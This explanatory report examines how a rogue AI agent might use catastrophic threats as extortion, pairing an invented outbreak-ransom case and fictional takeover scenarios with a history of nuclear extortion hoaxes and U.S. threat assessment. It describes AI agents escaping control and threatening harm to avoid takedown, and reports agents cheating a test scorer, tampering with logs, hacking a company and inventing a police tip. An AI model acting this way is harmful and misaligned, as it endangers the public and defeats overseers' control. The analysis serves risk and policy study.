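# Catastrophic Threats as Extortion by Autonomous AI Agents

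## What is catastrophic extortion by an AI agent?

Catastrophic extortion is a demand backed by a *catastrophic threat*, meaning a threat of mass deaths or of the failure of services that a large population depends on, such as electricity or water. People have tried it, for example by claiming to have nuclear bombs. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions on a computer (running code, sending messages, paying bills) as well as answering questions. If an agent were running where nobody could switch it off, it might make the same kind of demand. The following case is invented.

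> In this invented case, an AI agent runs on servers that it rents under false names from four hosting companies. It pays the bills with money it earns online, and the company that built it lost track of it months ago. The police have recently begun to close its accounts. The agent sends the health ministry a message claiming that it can cause an outbreak of a deadly disease, and that it will do so in ten days unless the government pays it a large sum in cryptocurrency. An hour later, it offers to drop the demand for money if the police leave its accounts alone.

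The program in this case is a *rogue agent*, meaning an AI system that acts on its own, keeps itself running and is under no person's effective control. A chatbot that writes a threat does not keep itself running, because its owner can turn it off. A criminal gang's AI hacking tool may run for weeks, but it is not a rogue agent because the gang controls it. An agent can be rogue however it got loose, whether a thief copied it out of a laboratory or an owner set it to earn money and then lost the ability to recall it.

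In this report, calling an agent "rogue" means only that nobody can stop it by telling it to stop or by unplugging a machine they own. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counts the word among the "unhelpful anthropomorphisms" that make for good headlines and obscure the important issues. That criticism is fair when a headline suggests mutiny. Similarly, asking whether an agent would carry out its threat means asking what it is likely to do, which doesn't require settling whether it wants anything.

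A *takedown* is any action that finds a rogue agent and stops it, such as closing its accounts or seizing its servers. If three of the four hosting companies act but the agent has a working copy at the fourth, the police have reduced the number of copies without stopping the agent.

### Extortion and ordinary trade

*Extortion* means demanding something from a victim by threatening harm that the threatener would otherwise have no reason to cause. It differs from the threats in ordinary bargaining because it leaves the victim worse off than if the threatener did not exist. A buyer who finds the price too high may threaten to leave the shop, but if the buyer does leave, the shopkeeper still has the goods and is no worse off than if the buyer had never come in. If the ministry refuses and the agent carries out its threat, people die in an outbreak that would not have happened without the agent.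 If the ministry pays, it is still poorer than it would have been.

It helps to write the outcomes down. Let D be the default, in which the agent makes no threat. Let S be the outcome in which the ministry surrenders, H the one in which it refuses and the agent does the harm, and B the one in which it refuses and the agent turns out to have been bluffing. The agent's preferences are

S > D > H, and B > H,

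and the ministry's are

D > S > H.

The agent makes the threat because it prefers surrender to the default. Carrying out the harm would leave the agent worse off than the default, so the harm is a threat rather than something it already planned to do. The ministry would rather surrender than suffer the harm, so the threat gives it a reason to comply. In a trade, the ministry would instead compare the deal with the default, because a refusal returns both parties to it. An agent that offered to sell a vaccine against a naturally occurring disease would be trading, even at an exploitative price.

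The agent's preference for B over H is a problem for it, because once the ministry has refused, the agent does better by dropping the matter. A good deal of bargaining theory concerns the conditions under which a threat can still benefit whoever makes it.

This scheme depends entirely on the default, D, and people disagree about defaults. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans assumed that the normal state of affairs was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, which the Soviet Union was upsetting. The Soviets assumed that a country may station missiles with its allies, as the United States did in Turkey, so each government could see the other as the one making threats. The same dispute could arise over the agent's second message. Someone might argue that the agent was quietly paying its bills until the police disturbed it, so the message is self-defence. Using a world without the agent as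 the default avoids deciding who started it. In that world there is no outbreak and nobody threatens one, so the message is extortion whether or not the takedown was justified.

### Money and protection

Asking for money is *compellence*: using a threat to make someone do something, such as pay. Asking for protection from takedown is *deterrence*: using a threat to keep someone from doing something. (Strictly, the police in the invented case have already begun, so the agent has to make them stop before it can keep them from starting again.)

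The two demands put different burdens on the government. Payment happens once, on a known day, and both sides can check that the money arrived. Protection has no end date, so the government has to keep leaving the agent alone, perhaps for years, and the agent has to remain able to cause the outbreak for as long as it relies on the threat. Protection also needs more people to cooperate. A hosting company may close an account over an unpaid bill, or a foreign police force may seize a server without having heard of the bargain, and the agent may be unable to tell such accidents from a breach. Protection is tempting to grant because it costs the treasury nothing on the day and requires no announcement.

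Money and protection may serve much the same purpose for a rogue agent, because an agent that has to rent servers would probably spend a good part of any ransom on staying in operation.

### What the ministry has to judge

The ministry has ten days, and it needs to know whether the agent can cause an outbreak, whether it would, and whether it would stop if paid. A *credible threat* is one that the victim has reason to think the threatener can and would carry out, so credibility covers only the first two questions.

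AI systems have already made threats they had no means to carry out. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot told Seth Lazar, a professor at the Australian National University, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you", and then promised to ruin him. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), most people were not very worried because they knew the chatbot could do none of this. The piece argues that this reassurance no longer holds, since an agent can now do whatever a person could do on a computer. That may be right about exposing a professor's secrets, but causing an outbreak takes more than a computer. The ministry receiving such a threat would have to ask what resources or people the agent has outside its servers.

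Whether the agent *would* carry out its threat is harder to judge, partly because a message proves little about who sent it or why. It may come from a person posing as an AI, or from an AI system that has no plan at all. In July 2026, during a test in which it browsed public websites, Anthropic's model Claude filled in the Philadelphia police's form for tips on unsolved homicides and invented an eyewitness account. BagheeraAltered (2026), in *Anthropic's AI filed a fake murder tip with Philadelphia police*, traced the episode to a gap in the model's permissions. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or buy anything, but had not mentioned forms. The tip contained no demand, and it went to the police's spam folder. Anthropic found it in late September and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. An official who reads an alarming message from an AI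 has to consider that it may be an episode like this one, a bluff or a real threat.

Extortion also depends on *assurance*, the victim's reason to believe that the harm will not follow if it meets the demand. Without assurance, even a wholly credible threat gives the ministry no reason to pay, since it would lose the money and might have the outbreak anyway. An agent that has taken one payment can ask for another. Unlike a human extortionist, an AI agent can also copy itself, and a promise by the copy that wrote to the ministry may not bind the copy at the fourth hosting company.

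### Published scenarios

Writers on AI have imagined parts of this situation in fiction and in forecasts written as fiction. The most detailed is *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, an online scenario that branches off from *AI 2027*, an earlier imagined history of AI development. It uses "rogue AIs" to mean self-replicating systems that operate without human oversight. The first wave appears in mid-2026, after someone releases a sufficiently capable model for anyone to download. By November 2026, about 100,000 copies are running. Of these, 70% earn money, 20% take part in cyberwarfare, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3%, or about 3,000 copies, have destructive goals. Many of the copies that earn money still send it to the people who launched them, but the scenario counts them as rogue because nobody can control them any longer.

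The destructive copies attack power grids and water treatment plants, but most of the attacks fail. They also contact terrorist groups, but cannot yet give them meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction. In 2027, after a stronger model called Agent-2 has become generally available, a terrorist organisation sets a small cluster of Agent-2 copies to work on a biological weapon, "planning to hold millions of people for ransom". Poor laboratory equipment slows the work by months. The extortionists here are humans using AI as a tool, so whether they would carry out the threat, or stop once paid, are questions about a familiar kind of terrorist group.

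Two other details in the *Rogue Replication Timeline* are more relevant to the invented case. Governments cannot remove every rogue agent without shutting down most data centres, so they target the most harmful first, which is one reason the destructive share stays small. An agent that threatened an outbreak would be among their first targets. Many countries in the scenario also make it a crime to pay a rogue AI. These details are guesses about policy, and the population figures are also forecasts. November 2026 has passed, and nobody has publicly reported a population of self-sustaining agents close to that size.

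In *Scale was all we needed at first*, a self-described "hasty speculative fiction vignette", the AI makes the demands itself. A model escapes from Google DeepMind and runs without permission in at least seven of Google's data centres. Within days there are reports of people losing millions of dollars to scams, of "oddly specific threats" that force people to deliver raw materials to unknown recipients, and of attacks on public infrastructure. The model, now calling itself ALICE, then phones the US president on a supposedly secure line. An assistant reports that "She has demands", and the story ends before the reader learns what they are.

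One character suggests that ALICE may want to trade, since it still needs computing power, wealth and perhaps materials for robots. Readers who commented on the story doubted this. One thought ALICE might only pretend to want a trade, and another thought it was stalling because humans had discovered its escape before it could defend itself. They accepted that ALICE could do great harm, but they saw no assurance that meeting its demands would end the threat.

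Two further stories involve stronger AIs. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, a system called Clippy takes over a billion devices and eliminates humanity within a month, so it has no use for a ransom. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, a system called U3 first releases engineered pathogens, then promises the survivors vaccines in return for surrender. Compared with a world without U3, this is extortion with the harm already under way, though someone who took the plague as the default could call it a trade. Demands made in advance seem to suit an AI like ALICE, which is strong enough to hurt people but still needs things they have. These stories show what people who think about escaped AI systems have found plausible, but they are not evidence that an AI would behave this way.

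### The record to December 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a catastrophic threat by a rogue agent, though there has been plenty of alarm about such agents. In September, Associated Press' *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) described researchers who found it increasingly plausible that an AI would break away to pursue its own agenda. In November, IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reported a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that rogue agents could take over the internet. Both fears are about agents seizing computer systems rather than bargaining with a government.

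The incidents behind the alarm involved no such bargaining either. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each in a separate sandbox (software meant to isolate a program), used an unauthorised message board. Agents coordinating there hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. The agents were trying to get a better score on a test. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, describes agents working together for days to trick the scoring program into accepting cheats, including by trying to tamper with logs. Thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, also used an abandoned German wiki to trade answers on a timed test, and volunteers soon found other gathering places, according to Axios' *Researchers playing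 rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own on July 28. Its staff were testing agents with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, and found that several had engaged in sustained, potentially harmful activity directed at real people and organisations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but these agents were running on the institute's own research systems, unlike the agent in the invented case. AI agents have also been used in actual extortion, but for ordinary ransoms and with people in charge. Dmytro Sizov (2026), writing in Ukrainian in *The First Autonomous AI Ransomware Attack Needed Human Control*, reported that in one attack that became public in July, an agent wrote its own ransom note, but a person had chosen the victim and supplied the servers.

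METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a broader count, had listed 44 cases by June 2026 of agents taking steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone about it. No agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs. In some cases, agents did nearly what it would have taken to set up a minimal rogue deployment, but keeping one running against a determined effort to shut it down looked well beyond their abilities. The list predates the July incidents and leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. METR also relied largely on what companies chose to make public, and could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had missed or chosen not to disclose. Governments, too, might well keep quiet about a message like the one in the invented case.

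## Has anyone extorted money with a nuclear threat?

There is no public case of anyone collecting money by threatening to set off a nuclear bomb. Americans have received several hundred nuclear threats since 1970, and almost all of the people who made them had neither a bomb nor nuclear material. The closest anyone came was in 1972, when an airline paid hijackers who were threatening to crash its plane into a reactor. A few other people who made threats had real radioactive material. Their threats are more informative than the hoaxes for the ministry in the invented case, because they give some idea of what happens when a threat is partly true.

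### Threats without a bomb

In October 1970 the mayor of Orlando, Florida, found a note on his windscreen, typed in red. The writer claimed to have hidden a "nuclear fission device" in the city and demanded safe passage out of the country and money, which Gizmodo puts at $1 million. According to Reed, who wrote up a 2012 talk on the government's nuclear search team, the science in the note was garbled. A second, handwritten note included a drawing of the bomb that an expert thought roughly accurate. The police had to take the threat seriously because the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency then responsible for nuclear matters, had no procedure for such a case. The second note also had a return address. The house there was abandoned, but neighbours told the police that a boy sometimes mowed the lawn. The boy was 14, and his handwriting matched the note. Neither Reed nor Gizmodo mentions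 a payment or a staged drop (a fake ransom that police leave as bait).

In May 1974 the FBI received a letter warning that a nuclear bomb would go off somewhere in Boston unless $200,000 was left at a particular spot. Richelson (2009), in *The Nuclear Emergency Search Team, 1974-1996*, a collection of declassified documents, describes how a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had to assemble a search team at short notice. Two US nuclear security officials, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), call the search a debacle in which the scientists landed at one airport and their equipment at another. The threat was a hoax, but the embarrassment led the government to set up the Nuclear Emergency Search Team (NEST). In his summary, Richelson does not say who wrote the letter or whether anyone left money or a decoy at the spot.

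In 1975, somebody demanded $30 million for not setting off a nuclear bomb in New York City. The letter included a drawing, apparently by someone with "more than a passing acquaintance with nuclear physics". FBI agents left a fake ransom at the drop site, but nobody came for it and the sender never wrote again. The sender may have noticed the police, lost heart, or never meant to collect.

That November, someone signing as "Fision" wrote to the president of Union Oil of California that a 20-kiloton bomb, somewhat larger than the one dropped on Hiroshima, was on company property around Los Angeles. NEST searched the company's offices with radiation detectors in briefcases and found nothing. The FBI caught the writer, who went to prison. Neither Richelson nor the Bulletin article mentions a payment.

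Two of these hoaxers, one of them a schoolboy, produced a passable drawing of a bomb. *Proof of capability* is a threatener's evidence that it can do the harm it threatens, and it has to be hard for a bluffer to produce. A drawing is weak proof because anyone who has read enough can make one. Building a bomb also takes plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and nobody in these four cases offered a sample of either.

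### The airline that paid

In November 1972 three men with guns and hand grenades hijacked Southern Airways Flight 49. Their leader, Louis Moore, had a dispute with the city of Detroit, according to Slate's *Louis Moore hijacked a plane to teach the city of Detroit*. The hijackers demanded $10 million and threatened to fly the plane into a nuclear reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The airline delivered $2 million. The co-pilot told the Associated Press (2017) that the company kept the shortfall secret even from the crew, and that both the crew and the hijackers believed the full $10 million had been delivered. After receiving the money, the hijackers refused to release the passengers and went on to Cuba, where the authorities arrested them.

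It is hard to say how much the threat to the Oak Ridge reactor contributed to the $2 million payment, and Southern Airways might well have paid the same sum without it. CFR Education, the teaching site of the Council on Foreign Relations, presents the payment as a response to a potential nuclear disaster, but the hijackers were also holding the passengers hostage. Slate describes airlines of the period as willing to meet any hijacker's demands. They expected to get the passengers and the plane back unharmed, and usually to recover the ransom after an arrest, so they had decided that occasional hijackings were cheaper than screening everybody at every airport.

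Flight 49 is still the best available example of a nuclear threat that earned money. Unlike the letter writers, the hijackers didn't need uranium or a drawing to make their threat credible, because everyone could see that they had an aircraft. The airline had no assurance that paying would free the passengers, and they stayed on the plane after it paid. From January 5, 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration had airports screen all passengers and their hand luggage.

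### Stolen uranium in Wilmington

The best-documented American case with real nuclear material began on Monday, January 29, 1979, when the general manager of a General Electric fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina, found a letter and a small vial of uranium dioxide powder at his office door. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *IE Investigation Report No. 70-1113/79-04* (1979), the writer claimed to have two five-gallon containers of the powder, and gave their serial numbers and their combined weight of about 145 pounds. He demanded $100,000 in cash by Thursday.

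If the money did not come, he would send samples to newspaper editors, senators and leaders of anti-nuclear groups. If he still was not paid, he would scatter one container of powder through an unnamed large American city, and then the other through a second city unless he received a further $100,000. By Wednesday, the day before the deadline, a second vial had already reached the Wilmington Star-News, with a note suggesting that the paper ask the plant about it. The editor gave the vial and the note to the FBI.

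The manager could check the claim in minutes. The serial numbers were genuine and the containers were missing from where they should have been. According to the company's own account, *Safeguards System Response in an Actual Uranium Diversion Incident* (Hendry, 1980), General Electric had already noticed they were missing and begun looking into it before the letter arrived.

The writer had given good proof that he had the uranium, but it probably could not have done the harm he threatened. The stolen material was 66 kilograms of uranium enriched to 2.6 percent, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *FOIA/PA-2008-0119* (2008). Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90 percent or more, so nobody could have made a bomb from the stolen material without an enrichment plant. A commission spokesman said a person would have to stand in a visible cloud of the powder for about ten minutes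 to be injured, according to The Press' *F.B.I. thwarts uranium plot* (1979). Scattering it in a city would probably have caused a panic and an expensive clean-up, but few or no injuries.

The FBI arrested a suspect on Thursday, the day of the deadline. The suspect, a 39-year-old temporary employee of a General Electric subcontractor, directed agents to the cans in a field about eight kilometres from the plant. General Electric got all the material back, and none of these accounts mentions a ransom payment.

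The details that made the letter believable also narrowed the list of suspects, because few people could have taken those containers or known their serial numbers. NEST scientists and a psychologist of language at Syracuse University correctly inferred from the letter that the writer had no technical training and probably worked at the plant. Unlike a hoaxer, an extortionist who proves that he has something rare risks revealing where he got it.

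The day after the arrest, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission prepared *Information Notice No. 79-02, Attempted Extortion* (1979) to warn every fuel plant the commission licensed that the case might provoke others to try the same thing.

### Caesium in a Moscow park

Shamil Basayev, a Chechen separatist commander, repeatedly threatened attacks on Russian civilians during 1995, including with radioactive material, to make the Russian army stop its operations in Chechnya. He did not ask for money. According to the chronology in Kolesnikova's *Case study*, Basayev showed a container at a press conference on October 14 and claimed that his people had hidden four identical ones around Russia. On November 21 he gave an interview to Elena Masyuk of the Russian television channel NTV and showed her on a map where to look in Moscow's Izmailovsky Park. Two days later she dug a yellow package out of a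 snowdrift there.

The package contained caesium-137, a radioactive material that hospitals use in cancer treatment. Russia's emergencies ministry measured 600 microroentgens an hour one metre away. *Nuclear stunt strikes fear in heart of Russia*, a news report by Reeves from the time, gives a consistent figure of at least 30 times the normal background. The authorities checked the rest of the city with 46 mobile sensors and found nothing unusual. A senior official of the Federal Security Service said the object was harmless to anyone five metres away and contained the kind of material used to calibrate equipment.

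Sources disagree on some details. The ministry put the weight at about 15 kilograms. According to Frontline's *Izmailovsky Park*, the CIA put it at 32 and thought there was probably only a little caesium inside. The Federation of American Scientists' *Chechnya Special Weapons* repeats an unofficial remark by a Russian security officer that the object was part of a hospital X-ray machine. Zaitseva and Hand, who drew on a Stanford University database of nuclear smuggling, write that Basayev ordered four containers to be buried in the park. The other accounts describe one, and the figure of four may come from confusion with the number he claimed to have hidden around the country.

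The Associated Press' *Radioactive Material Uncovered In Moscow Park* reported that Basayev told NTV the Kremlin should regard the caesium as his part toward "disarmament". In December he displayed another container and threatened to explode it in water or in the air, but nothing followed. Bale, of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, finds that these threats had no tangible effect on the Russian authorities, except perhaps to harden their stance. Basayev stopped making such threats after the 1996 ceasefire.

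The same man had won a concession from the Russian government a few months before the caesium threat. In June 1995 he and 200 fighters seized a hospital in the southern Russian town of Budyonnovsk with nearly 2,000 people inside. After several failed rescue attempts, the government gave him safe passage back to Chechnya in return for the hostages. The hostages were visibly in danger, and safe passage was something the government could grant that week. With the caesium he was asking it to give up a war, and the sample he offered as proof was so weak that officials could play it down. Either difference might explain why the second threat failed. Bale adds that Chechen commanders never carried out their radiological threats. He takes this as a sign that the threats were psychological warfare, though he thinks the fighters could have set off a container of radioactive material if they had wanted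 to.

Thieves made a similar demand in Moldova in 1992. They stole a box of radioactive material in the breakaway region of Transnistria and threatened to blow it up unless the fighting there stopped. Zaitseva and Hand mention the case only briefly, among 20 malicious acts with radioactive material in the Stanford database. Most of their other examples are murders, attempted murders and plots against officials, in which nobody made a demand.

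### Threats since 1996

Public details become scarcer after the mid-1990s. NEST had been fairly open with the press until then, and Richelson notes that it became more secretive after the September 11 attacks.

One later case combined a demand for money with real radioactive material, which came from a workplace, as in Wilmington. An insider stole caesium-137 sources from a store in Neuquén, Argentina, that belonged to the oil-drilling business Baker Atlas. The perpetrators demanded $500,000 and threatened to "make this city glow". *Triborder Radioactive Material Trafficking and Threat Environment* (Streeper, 2008, with later additions) describes the case, citing newspaper coverage from October 2009, but does not say whether anyone paid or whether the police caught the thieves.

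Other incidents looked like extortion at first but involved no demand for payment. In 2000 the Japanese police arrested a man who had mailed radioactive thorium to the prime minister's residence and nine government departments, with a warning about exports of nuclear material to North Korea. In October 2001 the CIA told President Bush of a report that terrorists might have a nuclear weapon, possibly on its way to New York. NEST and the FBI searched more than 900 locations in the city, on and off for almost four years, and found nothing. The report was wrong, and nobody had demanded anything.

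### Counting the hoaxes

The published totals for the United States come from different people who counted slightly different things. TIME's January 1996 report *Nuclear Ninjas* gave the figures that writers on the subject often repeat. In its review of Richelson's book on NEST, the Federation of American Scientists mentions a list of events that Richelson compiled himself.

| Source | Period | Threats | Times NEST went into action |
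|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists, on Richelson's book | 1970–1993 | 103 | not given |
| Richelson, document collection | 1974–1996 | more than 100, including other incidents | about 12 deployments |
| TIME | 1975–January 1996 | 110 | about 30 mobilisations |
| Gizmodo | 1975–1989 | not given | at least 18 major investigations |
| Reed | 1970–about 2012 | some 350 | not given |

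The first three totals for threats roughly agree. The figures for NEST's activity do not, most likely because the writers were counting different things. For example, a team that packs its equipment but never leaves has mobilised without deploying. Reed also counts about 30 "exercises and deployments" between 1975 and 1994, so TIME's 30 may include some exercises.

Nobody has reported a working nuclear bomb behind any of the 350 threats. TIME called all 110 threats in its count hoaxes, which is slightly too strong if that count includes Wilmington, where NEST deployed and the uranium was real. Reed's "virtually all" is safer. Richelson writes that only a dozen threats required deployments and that "the others were hoaxes", which could suggest that the dozen were real. They generally were not. NEST also deployed to Union Oil, for example, and there was no bomb.

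Reed's total implies that threats became more frequent. If these writers were all counting the same thing, there were about 240 threats in the 16 years after TIME's article, or 15 a year, compared with about four a year in Richelson's list. Some of that rise may come from differences in counting, because Reed includes threats to spread radioactive material and to attack reactors, and officials may have begun recording messages they would once have thrown away.

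### What the hoax rate can tell a government

An official can use the count to estimate how likely a threat is to be real before anyone has examined the message. If each threat has the same chance, p, of being backed by a real nuclear bomb, the chance of finding no bomb in n threats is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 110 threats, that chance falls below 5% once p exceeds about 2.7%, and with 350 threats, once p exceeds about 0.9%. An official in 2012 could therefore have been fairly confident that fewer than one nuclear threat in a hundred was real, and the true figure may have been far lower.

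Even so, a rate that low would not justify ignoring the letters. If a bomb in a city would kill 100,000 people and one letter in a thousand were real, the expected toll would be 100 deaths per letter. It makes sense to read each letter carefully while expecting it to be a hoax.

The calculation assumes that the next sender is much like the previous ones, who included a schoolboy, a temporary worker with access to a storeroom, and at least one person who knew some physics. Nearly all of them could easily send a letter but could not get a nuclear bomb. That is why the hoax rate is high, and it would be lower for a threat that is easier to carry out.

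Extortion threats involving conventional bombs are sometimes real. In August 1980, men pretending to deliver a copying machine left a metal box containing about 1,000 pounds of dynamite at Harvey's casino, near Lake Tahoe, with a demand for $3 million. The bomb's designer later claimed to have lost $750,000 there. Bomb technicians, including some from NEST, studied the box for more than 30 hours, then tried to separate the detonators from the dynamite with a small explosive charge. The bomb went off and demolished a large part of the building, which had already been evacuated. An official who had dismissed the note because nearly all nuclear threats are hoaxes would have been using the wrong statistic. A ministry that receives a threat from an AI agent has a similar problem, because there are no earlier cases of rogue agents from which to calculate a hoax rate.

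No government is publicly known to have faced an extortionist with a working nuclear bomb, so the hundreds of failed letters are evidence only about bluffs, and a threat backed by a real device could still succeed. The few cases with something real behind them had mixed results. The airline paid the hijackers of Flight 49, the FBI caught the Wilmington thief within days, Moscow gave Basayev nothing for his caesium, and the outcome in Neuquén is unclear. Successes may also be missing from the public record, because a company or government that had quietly paid would have good reason not to mention it. The United States did not even acknowledge that NEST existed until 1977.

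A hoax can also succeed if the victim believes it. The FBI took the New York letter of 1975 seriously enough to prepare a fake ransom, and the scheme ended because nobody came to collect it. Somebody would have had to pick it up at the drop site, probably with the police watching, whereas a rogue agent that asks for cryptocurrency doesn't need to send anyone.

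## How did governments judge nuclear threats and respond to them?

The best-documented system for handling nuclear threats is American and has two stages. Specialists first study the message to judge whether its author could have a bomb. A search team goes out only if the specialists cannot dismiss the threat. They dismissed most threats at the first stage, using few resources. That stage relied partly on what writers revealed about themselves, and a message from an AI agent would reveal much less.

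### From Boston to NEST

When the Boston letter of May 1974 arrived, no federal team existed to look for a hidden nuclear bomb, so the Los Alamos physicist William Chambers had to assemble one. He had helped search for a nuclear weapon lost in a plane crash at Palomares, Spain, in 1966, according to Oman (2014), in *Who you gonna call?*, a history thesis that draws on Richelson's book about NEST. His team hurriedly rented vans but had no power drills to fit its radiation detectors into them. Meanwhile, the FBI left $200,000 in counterfeit bills at the place named in the letter, and nobody collected them. By Oman's account, the affair ended before the scientists could begin their search.

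Gerald Ford, who became president that August, thought the performance appalling and set the creation of a proper team in motion, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article. The order itself came from Major General Ernest Graves, who ran military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission. He sent it to Mahlon Gates, the manager of the commission's Nevada office. The archive that published it gives the date as November 18, 1974, though the stamp on the scan looks more like the 16th. In the Atomic Energy Commission's *Responsibility for Search and Detection Operations* (1974), Graves put Gates in charge of the commission's searches for lost or stolen nuclear weapons and material, and of its field response to bomb threats and threats to scatter radioactive material. Gates had six duties:

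- keep plans ready for sending out search equipment, using the resources of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories;
- take control of the commission's staff and contractors at the site;
- make contact with the senior FBI agent, or whoever else was in overall charge, and support that person;
- keep an up-to-date catalogue of the commission's special radiation detectors;
- provide logistics and communications;
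- arrange for scientific advisers and technical staff to be available.

Gates could plan, but headquarters kept the power to approve each use of the detectors. Graves was also extending an assignment from January 1973, when Gates had taken over the deployment of SANDS, which was probably detection equipment, so some planning seems to have begun before Boston. All six duties concern searching, and Graves did not ask Gates to work out which threats were real.

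Sources date NEST to either 1974 or 1975. Richelson treats the 1974 memo as the basis for the team, while Oman dates the team to 1975. According to a text on The Black Vault, a website that publishes released government documents, the Energy Research and Development Administration set up NEST in 1974. That can't be quite right, because the agency only took over from the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1975. Graves probably gave the order in 1974, and the Nevada office put the team together over the following months. By November 1975 NEST was searching Union Oil's offices in Los Angeles. Between calls, its members worked at their ordinary jobs in weapons design, health physics or computing.

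### Judging the letter

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 put the FBI in charge of responding to nuclear extortion inside the United States, and it has kept that role since. In June 1976 it signed an agreement with the energy agency on how to divide the work. The Department of Energy's internal order *Nuclear Emergency Search Team* (1991) sets out how requests for NEST's help were handled. A request went to the department's emergency operations centre, which alerted the official responsible for military applications, the Nevada office and the Office of Threat Assessment. The Office of Threat Assessment ran the Communicated Threat Credibility Assessment Program and kept a duty officer on call at all hours to deal with the intelligence agencies.

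A *credibility assessment* is an official judgment of whether a threat is real, based on its technical content, its practicality and its author. The government began building a permanent capability to make these assessments in 1977, three years after Boston. According to The Black Vault, the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission paid for a project in which Livermore directed the technical work of specialists from its own staff, Los Alamos, the RAND Corporation and the Syracuse Research Corporation. Officials used the assessments to decide whether to deploy NEST and, if they did, to give the team its initial guidance.

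Someone who knew about weapons had to judge from the drawing or description whether the bomb in the letter would work. In Orlando, an armament officer from a nearby air base judged the schoolboy's sketch workable, and the police then left money at the vacant house, according to Oman. Experts could also miss an important drawing. During Mirage Gold, a 1994 exercise in New Orleans, responders recovered drawings of one mock bomb's firing system from a safe house but failed to recognise them, although the drawings could have helped them disable the bomb.

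The assessors also had to ask whether the person could have done it. For a nuclear bomb, that mostly means asking where the plutonium or enriched uranium came from. The question is useful because governments and companies guard and count such material. In Wilmington, the plant's own records settled the question. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff make a similar check with the FBI and the Department of Energy when somebody offers to sell nuclear material, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment*.

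### What the wording gave away

The third source of evidence was the writing itself. A famous precedent is the 1932 kidnapping of Charles Lindbergh's baby, in which misspellings such as "anyding" in the ransom notes pointed to a German speaker, and the man later convicted was German.

Researchers at Syracuse University and the FBI Academy turned this kind of reading into a method, summarised in *Threat analysis psycholinguistic approach*. A computer scanned every sentence, word, syllable, pause and comma in a message for signs of the author's origins, background and psychology. Examiners could also compare the message with others whose authors they knew. Comparison may identify the author, but only if the police already have something else he wrote. Without an earlier sample, examiners can still profile him, but a description such as "no technical training" fits a great many people.

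The nuclear assessment project produced its own report, *Using Stylistic Analysis to Assess Threat Messages*, in October 1985. J. E. Peterson of RAND wrote it, according to Morisy's public-records request for the report. It was part of the effort to solve what The Black Vault's introduction to it calls one of the "thorniest problems": deciding whether a threat is credible enough to send NEST. Style can help only indirectly, because it cannot show whether a bomb exists. It may suggest that the writer is a bored teenager or a trained engineer, and an engineer is more likely to have built one.

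Wilmington is the usual example of success, though it is unclear how much Murray Miron, the Syracuse psychologist who studied the letter, helped to find the thief. Richelson lists the preliminary report on the letter's language under February 1, 1979, the day the FBI made its arrest. Miron correctly inferred that the writer worked at the plant, but this was easy because the letter quoted the serial numbers of containers that had gone missing from the plant. His other correct inference, that the writer had no technical training, shows more skill.

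It is hard to calculate how reliable these readings were across all the letters, because examiners learn whether a profile was right only if the police catch the writer. The FBI never found out who wrote the New York letter of 1975. The solved cases probably overrepresent careless writers, who are also the easiest to profile. Later researchers have been cautious about relying on text alone. In *Using Computerized Text Analysis to Assess Threatening Communications and Behavior*, Chung and Pennebaker (2011) argue that understanding a threat means examining what the sender does, thinks and feels as well as what he writes, and the recipient's world.

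### The search and the arrest

Richelson notes that the first assessment often concluded that NEST did not need to respond at all. If officials wanted a search, the 1991 procedure let them send a small advance party, which met the FBI and local authorities, made its own initial assessment and found somewhere to work. Only the deputy assistant secretary for military application could approve sending the full team. By 1996 NEST could send 600 people and 150 tons of equipment to a site, but it had never sent more than 45 people.

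To avoid notice, the searchers carried detectors disguised as briefcases or lunch bags and listened to the readings through earpieces. One neutron detector from 1978, called a "suitcase", weighed 32 kilograms and had to travel in a vehicle. Radiation from ordinary sources could cause false alarms. About 40 NEST members went to Los Angeles for the Union Oil search, and at one point they thought they had found something dangerous, but the source was natural.

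By the time of the long New York search that began in 2001, the team had a better way to handle such readings. Vans with fairly simple detectors drove a grid around likely buildings. If a reading passed a set threshold, a second van brought a more precise instrument that could help identify the radioactive material, and scientists at the national laboratories judged the result. If the searchers had found a bomb, the same laboratories would have advised them on how to disable it. They would have looked above all for mechanisms meant to set it off if anyone tampered with it.

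Meanwhile, the FBI ran a criminal investigation, and the demand for money gave its agents a chance to catch the extortionist when he collected it. At Union Oil, the suspect picked up his ransom, agents followed his vehicle, and a court later convicted Frank James. The staged drops in Boston and New York failed only because nobody came. The investigation required no nuclear physics, and it could catch a hoaxer even if NEST's experts had misjudged his letter.

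### What secrecy and false alarms cost

A covert search avoids starting a panic over what is almost certainly a hoax, and it avoids alerting an extortionist with a real bomb that the police are close. It is hard to say how many panics secrecy prevented, because nobody can compare these cities with others where officials announced the threat.

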